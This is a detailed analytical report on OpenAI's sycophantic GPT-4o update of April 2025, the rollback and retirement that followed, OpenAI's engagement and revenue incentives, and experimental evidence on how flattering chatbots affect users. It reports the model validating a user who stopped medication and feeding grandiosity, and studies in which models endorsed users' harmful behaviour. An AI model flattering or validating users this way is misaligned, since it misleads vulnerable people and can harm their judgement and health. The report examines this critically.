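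- A user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. ChatGPT answered that this choice was "not 'wrong' — it's just revealing", as CNN (2025) reported.
- A user felt like both "god" and a "prophet". Nolan quotes the start of the reply: "That's incredibly powerful. You're stepping into something very big".
- A user had stopped taking medication and begun a "spiritual awakening journey". ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you."

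The toaster story was obviously a joke, and other users were also baiting the chatbot by then. The medication case would be much more serious if real, but Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* attributes it to a Reddit user's own description, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. Screenshots also leave out any earlier messages or custom instructions that might have shaped the answer. These examples are therefore poor evidence of how often ChatGPT behaved this way.

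OpenAI wrote that the updated model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions" in ways the company had not intended. That admission is broader than the word "annoying", which Altman used on X and many headlines repeated, and it is better evidence of what the update did.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This was a quick way to limit the damage because it required no retraining. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Altman posted on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would hopefully get it later that day.

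It is still unclear why people in the A/B tests liked a model that so many others mocked. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, compared the episode to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that won taste tests but flopped in shops. She guessed that people prefer a flattering answer when they compare two side by side, but tire of constant flattery. Alternatively, most users may never have disliked the update, and the complaints may have come from a vocal minority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users hated it", which would fit either explanation. OpenAI has not published its test results, so outsiders can't tell which is right.

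### What employees told reporters

For their investigation, Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The most important details about the April decision come from the anonymous interviews.

Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH did best in A/B tests. Four unnamed employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its posts, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but says only that users liked the model. If the employees are right, HH did best partly because of retention, one of the subjects on the states' list.

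Accounts also differ on what the expert testers noticed. An unnamed member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH "felt off" and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three unnamed employees added that the team had created a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, to discuss the sycophancy. The article places this before the release, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

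Both could be true if staff discussed the problem informally but nobody recorded it as a test finding. OpenAI acknowledged that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Slack messages are dated, so investigators could check this quite easily.

One earlier warning came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received odd emails about intense conversations with ChatGPT. The senders felt that it understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails "got it on our radar" as new behaviour to watch. He did not say that anyone had traced them to training on user feedback.

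*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed people who had worked on GPT-4o described a more specific warning. They said OpenAI had trained the model from early on with users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Versions trained heavily on this data barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but one did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors pick the better of two models' answers. Engineers therefore kept using the data in later updates, even though some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

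If that is accurate, OpenAI added the thumbs-up reward to a model it had already trained extensively on user approval. This would help explain why the rollback only partly worked. OpenAI said it had restored a version with "more balanced" behaviour, which was the March update, known internally as GG. But Altman had publicly complained that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" were "too sycophant-y and annoying", which would naturally include both GG and HH. The Times reports, without naming a source, that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

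Withdrawing the update removed the worst version but probably left ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. According to the Journal, OpenAI declared a "code orange" over the problem that spring and assigned more resources to it. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

### Replacement, return and retirement

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and immediately cut off access to the older model. It described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" and said it used fewer emojis. Platformer considered GPT-5 clearly better than its predecessors at coding, creative writing and other tasks, but many users wanted GPT-4o back. Some organised on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and VentureBeat reports that they valued the old model's conversational tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency. One user told Altman in a Reddit question session that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have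 grown to appreciate as a friend and companion".

OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, mainly because customers had asked for it. The company had already publicly acknowledged instances in which the model "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", according to a passage quoted by Willison.

Altman was fairly open about the conflict. When questions about GPT-4o dominated a livestream in late October, he said that some users "really love" the model and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want". He promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now. In December, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the same general kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and safety systems so that ChatGPT could be warm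 without being overly agreeable.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer versions now offered more warmth and more control over tone. That figure is a poor measure of how many people would have liked to use GPT-4o, because only subscribers paying at least $20 a month had access, and they had to select the model from a submenu for every new chat. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

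The same article gives another reason for the decision. Unnamed people briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention this. Both reasons could be genuine, but the internal one matters more to an investigation because it concerns what the company believed about a product it was still selling.

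The protests resumed. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would last and how much notice users would get. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that more than 20,000 people had signed petitions and that some users had begun building their own versions of the model. This time OpenAI went ahead, removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

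### What the protests show about users

Regulators regarded GPT-4o as a hazard, but the protesters wanted to keep it, and many of them valued the behaviour that worried its critics. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, told the Journal that her GPT-4o persona made her feel affirmed and understood. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Tech professor who sits on OpenAI's wellbeing council, saw a danger in this appeal, calling the model "very sycophantic" and saying it had kept many people "glued to it".

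These users mostly praised GPT-4o's warmth, so they didn't necessarily want a chatbot to mislead them. A chatbot can be warm without endorsing a false belief or a bad plan, but GPT-4o's users couldn't choose the warmth without the sycophancy, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which of the two someone is rewarding. A person who feels better after a conversation may also be a poor judge of whether the advice was good.

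The protesters were also a small and unusually devoted group, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. But their reaction fits the A/B results from April, where ordinary users apparently preferred the more flattering version. María Victoria Carro, an AI researcher at the University of Buenos Aires, told CNN that sycophancy reduces trust if it is "too obvious", which may explain why people still mocked the update after its release. They laughed at ChatGPT for praising the toaster rescue, but they may well enjoy the same tendency when it is milder and concerns their own lives. If so, users will tend to complain publicly about the crudest sycophancy but not about the kind they like.

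The protests complicate the states' position. OpenAI can point to people who say GPT-4o helped them and who were angry when they lost it. The attorneys general can answer that a customer's fondness for a product doesn't settle whether it is safe or whether the company described it honestly. The protests also show that reducing sycophancy can damage a company's goodwill among some of its most loyal customers, which gives it a commercial reason for caution.

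### What OpenAI admitted

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its own training changes had produced the sycophancy and that its release tests had missed it: "We didn't catch this before launch." Few companies have described a failure of this kind in such detail, and investigators can use the admission without a leaked document or anonymous employee to support it. OpenAI also accepted that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", rather than blaming users for clicking on flattering answers.

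The gap in testing is hard to blame on the limits of the science at the time. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to the Times, and OpenAI was still developing its own. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch.

OpenAI hedged its explanation of the causes with "may have" and "likely", and it did not concede that it had sought sycophancy or released the update to bring people back more often. On the public evidence, the sycophancy in this release looks like a side effect that OpenAI had reason to foresee, given the Model Spec's rule, the earlier discussions and the testers' unease. The employees' accounts of the Slack channel and the retention results would make that case considerably stronger, but they would not by themselves prove that anyone wanted a sycophantic model.

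Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI quotes the company's statement that GPT-4o had "skewed" towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", according to PPC Land (2026). Florida also alleges that OpenAI designed sycophancy into ChatGPT to keep people engaged, which goes well beyond what OpenAI said in the two posts.

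## How OpenAI measures and earns from user engagement

OpenAI gains when people return to ChatGPT and when they subscribe, but a longer conversation can cost the company more than it earns. Florida's allegation therefore rests on an idea that is only partly true, that OpenAI makes more money when people use ChatGPT more. "Engagement" can mean return visits, subscriptions or longer conversations, and some of these give OpenAI a much stronger reason than others to want a flattering chatbot.

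### What a chatbot company can count

OpenAI began tracking ChatGPT's usage closely in early 2023, a few months after launch. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. The tracking was controversial among colleagues, who were used to judging a project by how impressive the research was. Turley recalled them asking why it would matter "if people use the thing or not".

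A company in this position can track at least five things:

| Measure | What it counts | Why it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily or weekly active users | People who use the product at least once in that period | One quick question counts as much as five hours of chat |
| Retention | The share of users who come back after a given period | People may return because of usefulness, habit or attachment |
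| Messages per user | How much people write | A bad answer can lead to more messages than a good one |
| Session length | How long a visit lasts | A confusing product also keeps people longer |
| Conversion | The share of free users who start paying | Some cancel a month later |

OpenAI's headline number is weekly users, about 1.2 billion in December 2026. Fortune (2026) used an estimate of 100 million daily users, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote of hundreds of millions. Inside the company, dashboards displayed the daily number, and staff heard about GPT-4o's contribution to it in town-hall meetings and on Slack, according to the Wall Street Journal article that Low reproduced. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team.

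OpenAI can also measure how long people use ChatGPT. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* describes two March 2025 studies, from a joint project by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that singled out the top 10% of users by time spent with ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore has the data to optimise for time spent, but says it doesn't.

### From an A/B test to a release

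In a hypothetical test, OpenAI gives 100,000 randomly chosen users a new model and another 100,000 the current one. A week later, 61% of the first group and 60% of the second have come back. With groups this large, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.2 percentage points, so the one-point gap is almost certainly real. With only 1,000 people in each group, chance would typically produce a gap of about two points, so the same result would mean little. ChatGPT has enough users for OpenAI to run the larger test easily and detect effects that no individual user would notice.

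Among 1.2 billion weekly users, a one-percentage-point rise in retention means 12 million more people return the next week. If the rise lasts, the gain accumulates. For example, if 90% of users return each week and 120 million new or lapsed users replace the 10% who don't, the total stays at 1.2 billion. If retention rises to 91% and the same number of people keep arriving, the total climbs over several months towards 120 million ÷ 0.09, or about 1.33 billion.

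The managers then weigh retention against other results, such as scores for accuracy and safety. OpenAI also calculates an internal "win rate" by showing users two answers and asking which they prefer. None of these results shows *why* people preferred a version or came back to it. If the new model is better at maths and also more flattering, both changes raise its test results, and a company that doesn't measure flattery separately has no flattery score to weigh against the gain. OpenAI had no such score when it released the April 2025 update.

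The length of a test matters too, because a flattering model might please people for a week and irritate them after three months. OpenAI seems to have accepted this. In its August 2025 statement *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, the company said it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

### Subscriptions

On 3 December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo to stop pursuing "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue". For most people who use ChatGPT, that second step would be a subscription. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the memo from a Bloomberg report.

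ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, including those on business plans, or roughly one in twelve weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The cheapest US plan, ChatGPT Go, costs $8 a month. If the 133 million extra users in the example above subscribed at the same one-in-twelve rate and paid that price, they would bring in about $1 billion a year. The real figure could be well below that because people drawn back by a small change are probably less likely to pay. It could also be higher because many subscribers are on more expensive plans.

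A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes of use a month as for ten hours, so OpenAI's subscription revenue depends on people wanting more than the free version allows and then not canceling. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that the rate at which subscribers leave "remains a challenge". OpenAI's August 2025 statement says that if ChatGPT helps you, you will "decide to subscribe for the long haul". That is a fair account of why a useful product earns money, but a product that people found hard to give up would earn money the same way.

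### Advertising

The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that Altman once called advertising a "last resort" and found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". Digiday reports that in May 2025 he hired Fidji Simo, who had launched advertising in Facebook's news feed and later led the Facebook app. On 16 January 2026 Simo announced that ChatGPT would test ads in the United States, and the test began in February.

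Adults on the free and Go plans see labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for advertisers, the system chooses ads based on the current conversation, the ad itself and the advertiser's hints about relevant topics. If the user has switched on personalisation, it can also use signals from their wider activity in ChatGPT. Eligible ads then compete on relevance and price in a "second-price" auction, where the winner pays roughly just enough to beat the runner-up.

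Advertisers can pay for views or for clicks. OpenAI suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click. The Next Web reports that a sales document leaked in March offered a thousand views for as little as $15, or 1.5 cents each. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), by the end of August most campaigns paid by the click or aimed at a result such as a purchase, and advertising revenue had reached an annualized rate of $1 billion.

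Advertising is still a small business for OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, puts the company's total revenue at a rate of roughly $50 billion a year in November, so August's advertising rate would be about 2% of that. Both figures are annualised, meaning they are scaled up from a shorter period to twelve months, and OpenAI wouldn't tell Fortune how it does the calculation.

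In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Simo promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that the company would never sell users' data to them. Users could turn off personalisation. Simo also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and promised that the company would put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

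More messages give OpenAI more places to put an ad. However, the January rules keep ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, so a long, emotional exchange with a lonely user should earn little directly, and less than a short chat about which dishwasher to buy. Advertising therefore gives OpenAI a fairly weak reason to prolong the conversations that worry the states most, though someone who comes to trust ChatGPT as a confidant may also ask it for shopping advice.

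### Training data and valuation

Users also supply training data. According to the Journal, OpenAI's internal name for training on users' choices between pairs of answers was LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". More users make more choices, which OpenAI can use to train a model that people like better, and that model may attract more users. Of the ways OpenAI can profit from use, this is the only one that directly affects how ChatGPT behaves. There is no public figure for the data's monetary value.

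The last way OpenAI earns from engagement is through its valuation, since investors pay for expected growth. OpenAI missed its internal target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, Bloomberg reported, citing a Journal story. The disappointing user and sales numbers added to worries inside the company about paying for its computing infrastructure. A year later, OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Constantin, and expected to burn through $45 billion in cash in 2026. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the latest quarter. Still, OpenAI is not about to run out of money, since a source told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet.

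Brockman's memo could weaken these incentives, because free users who return every day but never pay or click on an ad now matter less to managers. But it could also strengthen them, because Brockman told staff to plan six months ahead instead of two years. A more likeable personality can raise usage within weeks, while any loss of trust may take longer to appear.

### When longer use costs money

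Each answer uses computing power, and answers late in a long chat tend to use more because the model must also process the earlier messages. OpenAI doesn't publish its cost per answer. If it were half a cent, a Go subscriber who asks for 800 answers a month would cost OpenAI $4, leaving $4 of the $8 fee. One who asks for 2,000 would cost $10, so OpenAI would lose $2 before counting any ad revenue.

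Free users cost OpenAI money from their first message. If one answer in ten carries an ad and each view earns 1.5 cents, advertising brings in 0.15 cents per answer, less than a third of the assumed cost of 0.5 cents. But a single $3 click would pay for 600 answers. When OpenAI began testing ads, it acknowledged the expense, saying that the free and Go plans need "significant infrastructure and ongoing investment". It also lets free users turn ads off in exchange for a lower usage limit, which suggests that it is not trying to maximise time spent.

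In a memo passage quoted in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026), Brockman similarly wrote that the more efficiently OpenAI uses its computing power, the more of it can go to "revenue-generating purposes". The exception is access to models sold by the amount used, where heavier use directly brings in more money. Among ordinary ChatGPT users, OpenAI's best customer is someone who comes back often, asks for little and keeps paying. This makes OpenAI's statements about time spent quite believable, but the company still has an incentive to increase retention.

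### Features that critics call engagement design

Memory saves users from repeating themselves, so someone with a nut allergy doesn't have to mention it every time they ask for a recipe. OpenAI lists expanded memory among the benefits of the Go plan. Memory also makes ChatGPT harder to leave, because a competitor's chatbot starts with no information about the user. Some doctors and victims' advocates told the Journal that such personalisation, which can extend to mirroring a person's tone, may have worsened some users' mental health problems.

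OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT warm and human-like. Over several years, its Model Behavior team turned what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call a "prudent robot" into an empathetic friend. The Decoder adds that Altman has repeatedly cited *Her*, a film about a man's romance with an AI operating system, as an inspiration. Warmth is useful because people sometimes need encouragement. OpenAI's August 2025 statement gives the example of a user who might want "a tailored pep talk" before a difficult conversation with their boss. Users can now also pick a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly", which lets them choose a less warm style.

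Many of ChatGPT's answers end with an offer to continue, such as to turn advice into a weekly plan. Often that is the obvious next step. OpenAI says that people come to ChatGPT with goals and that it can help them compare options and "move closer to taking action". An offer is harder to defend when ChatGPT has already answered the question and the offer mainly leads to another message. The Model Behavior team had roughly this objection to the April 2025 update.

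Notifications can bring people back when they had no plan to open the app, though their ordinary use is to report that something is ready. OpenAI has promoted agents that book appointments or summarise an inbox while the user is elsewhere, and in December 2026 it released Dots, an always-on agent, to paying users worldwide. Such agents need some way to notify users. There is little public evidence on how ChatGPT's notifications affect use, so the complaint about them is the weakest of the four for now.

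OpenAI has also added a feature that discourages long sessions. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has asked some users during long chats whether it is a good time for a break. OpenAI's example has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The announcement of the feature gave no figures on how many people stop.

### OpenAI's statements and its growth targets

OpenAI's August 2025 statement about time spent is consistent with a target for daily users, though critics often present the company's growth targets as contradicting it. OpenAI said that it cares less about "time spent or clicks" than about whether users do what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it also said that it watches whether people come back each day, week or month, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful". The company calls its aim "healthy engagement", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

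The statement establishes that OpenAI tracked retention and regarded it as a sign of quality, but not how much weight retention had when managers chose between models. Treating retention as a sign of quality is a weak inference. People do return to useful products, but employees say that more users also returned daily to the flattering version tested in April 2025. A return visit alone therefore doesn't show whether the user came back for usefulness or flattery.

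Two months later, in October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he told all staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. This is the clearest report of an engagement target, and Turley announced it alongside a complaint about how the model came across to users. It is unclear which changes, if any, staff made to the model to meet the target, since they could have pursued 5% growth with faster answers or better image tools.

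The better-known "code red" followed on 1 December 2025. Google had just released a model that beat OpenAI's best, and Altman told staff to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and work on ChatGPT. He wanted to improve its speed, reliability and personalisation, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. OpenAI has declared multiple code reds, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company used them to focus everyone on a single goal.

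The memo's top priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), the Journal article, links this priority to OpenAI's earlier training on such signals, which had sharply increased daily users. One person who had worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump", much bigger than a merely statistically significant one. The reporters write that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the method's worst effects and could now benefit from it.

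Only the quoted phrases come from Altman. The "wow" comes from an unnamed person, and the reporters supplied the account of what Altman believed. "User signals" could also mean only ratings and side-by-side choices, not retention data. Altman's own example of success was topping LM Arena, where visitors vote on answers. OpenAI says it had already adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. The memo therefore shows that Altman, under competitive pressure, asked for more training on user approval about seven months after that approach had gone badly wrong, but not that he asked for a more flattering model.

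### The link investigators would have to prove

Businesses commonly set growth targets and measure retention. To connect these practices with sycophancy, investigators would have to prove that engagement data influenced which behaviour OpenAI trained into a model or which version it released.

The evidence that engagement influences OpenAI's decisions is strongest for releases. The April 2025 update did well on retention, according to employees, but it also scored well on intelligence, and users liked its answers. If managers would have released it for those other reasons alone, the retention figure made no difference to the decision. Records of the launch decision could show which numbers managers looked at and what they said about them.

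The reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks measures approval. No public document shows OpenAI rewarding a model for bringing people back. The link between training and engagement would be much stronger if staff had chosen to train on approval because they knew it raised daily use. The remark about the "wow" bump suggests that at least some of them knew it did. Investigators would need to find out who saw that result and whether it affected what went into later models.

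The attorneys general may also ask when the company first understood the danger. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI staff argued over Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create AI friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people "coming back presented risks", and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

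## Evidence that sycophantic chatbots harm their users

The fact that OpenAI's staff foresaw harm doesn't show that it happened. The best evidence on whether it did comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers assign people to different chatbots by chance. The groups should be alike on average at the start, so a difference at the end probably comes from the chatbot. These experiments now cover ordinary users' judgment, relationships and loneliness fairly well, but they don't cover delusions or suicide. The evidence on those consists of OpenAI's statistics, chat logs, clinical reports and lawsuits.

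### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the tests of 11 models described earlier and three experiments on users. The models endorsed users' behaviour nearly 90% of the time on average, while people did so 39% of the time.

However, the researchers counted only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user did. The median model gave such an answer to just 885 of 3,027 requests for advice. The 47% endorsement rate for harmful acts also excludes answers that took no explicit side.

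The three experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute from Reddit in which most readers had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the difference between the sycophantic group's average and the other group's.

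| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic test. There, participants who received sycophantic advice felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote a message to the other person in a dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after critical advice.

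People also preferred the chatbot that sided with them. In the live chat, they trusted it 8–9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it for similar questions. This is the most direct experimental support for a link between sycophancy and retention, but it measures what people said they would do, not whether they came back. Telling participants that a human had written the reply made them trust it more but didn't change how much it swayed them, so a label saying "written by AI" would probably do little to protect users.

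The experiment's main weakness is its comparison group. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one live chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore measures the difference between an approving chatbot and a disapproving one, and part of that difference could come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. The team tried a neutral version, but participants often took it as approval.

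*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* does include a neutral chatbot, created by using a second AI step to remove any validating language from its answers. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't contradict the *Science* result, since people can feel more in the right without blaming the other side more. But it suggests that flattery has a smaller effect when the alternative is a neutral answer instead of a reprimand.

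### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

The same paper reports a longer experiment, in which the researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot at all. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers had picked because uncritical approval could do damage.

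People who used the sycophantic version became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. But they spent just as much time with other people. There was also no measurable difference in how understood they felt by others, their willingness to admit they might be wrong, or their emotional wellbeing.

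A gap of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale is too small to call an injury. It would matter more if it grew over months or years, but a three-week experiment can't establish whether it does. The effect was not concentrated among people with few social ties, so the study doesn't support the idea that isolated users are the most affected.

In a separate test, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

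### When sycophantic advice still improves decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found nearly the opposite of what most of their colleagues expected. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

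The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. The gap between people who started on opposite sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, which is modest compared with how much people's choices normally vary. People also became more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. This is probably because a sycophantic answer can still contain useful facts and objections that the user hadn't considered.

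Extra sycophancy weakened this benefit, but the more sycophantic chatbot still didn't push people further apart than they would have been without one. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would make choices more extreme.

Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. People in the other experiments preferred flattery, but the subject matter probably explains much of the difference. Someone choosing an investment wants to get it right, while someone who has fallen out with a sister may want to hear that it wasn't their fault. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that existing models may already flatter about as much as users like. If so, a company would gain little from making a chatbot more sycophantic but could lose users by making it much less so.

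The evidence on political opinions is less clear. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to think more highly of their own intelligence and empathy. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models in these experiments had no effect on attitudes to four divisive issues, and that only models made deliberately sycophantic or disagreeable sometimes did. The degree of sycophancy therefore seems to matter a great deal, and results from exaggeratedly sycophantic models may not apply to the chatbot that most people use.

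### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI studied a different question, whether using ChatGPT affects loneliness and dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a way of talking to it (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Every participant used ChatGPT, and the researchers did not randomise how long people used it or vary how sycophantic it was.

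The trial's most worrying finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and socialised less. They also scored higher on emotional dependence and on problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. These results held after the researchers accounted for people's scores at the start.

These findings are correlations, because participants chose how long to chat. A divorce, for example, might lead someone to talk to ChatGPT more that month and also make them lonelier. Participants averaged about five minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, far less than the hours-long conversations described in some lawsuits.

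The randomised part of the trial produced less evidence of harm. Voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent the same time with ChatGPT. But the assigned mode affected how long people chatted (4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice), so comparing people with equal use undoes some of the randomisation. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions, which is the safer reading.

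Across all the groups, loneliness and socialising fell slightly over the month. The study had no group that avoided chatbots, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT was responsible. They mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

A companion study of ordinary use outside the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Very heavy use was again associated with signs of dependence, but this too is only a correlation. The analysis focused on users of ChatGPT's voice mode, and the survey covered only people who chose to answer, so the results may not describe users in general.

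### Trials that randomise use itself

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, filled one of the gaps in the MIT trial. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. The two-week group also met people in person more often, but the longer break had no significant effect on emotional state or overall wellbeing.

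This is good evidence that ordinary use of AI assistants can make people slightly lonelier, but poor evidence about sycophancy, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said that during the break they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. An assistant could replace some human contact in this way even if it never flattered anyone.

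People who used AI for the most minutes a day benefited no more from the break than lighter users did. This is a reason to doubt that heavy use caused most of the loneliness among heavy users in the MIT trial. People who had used ChatGPT for longer overall did benefit more, perhaps because it had become part of their routines.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another trial, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Overall, the two groups did not differ in loneliness or in their relationships with other people.

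### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

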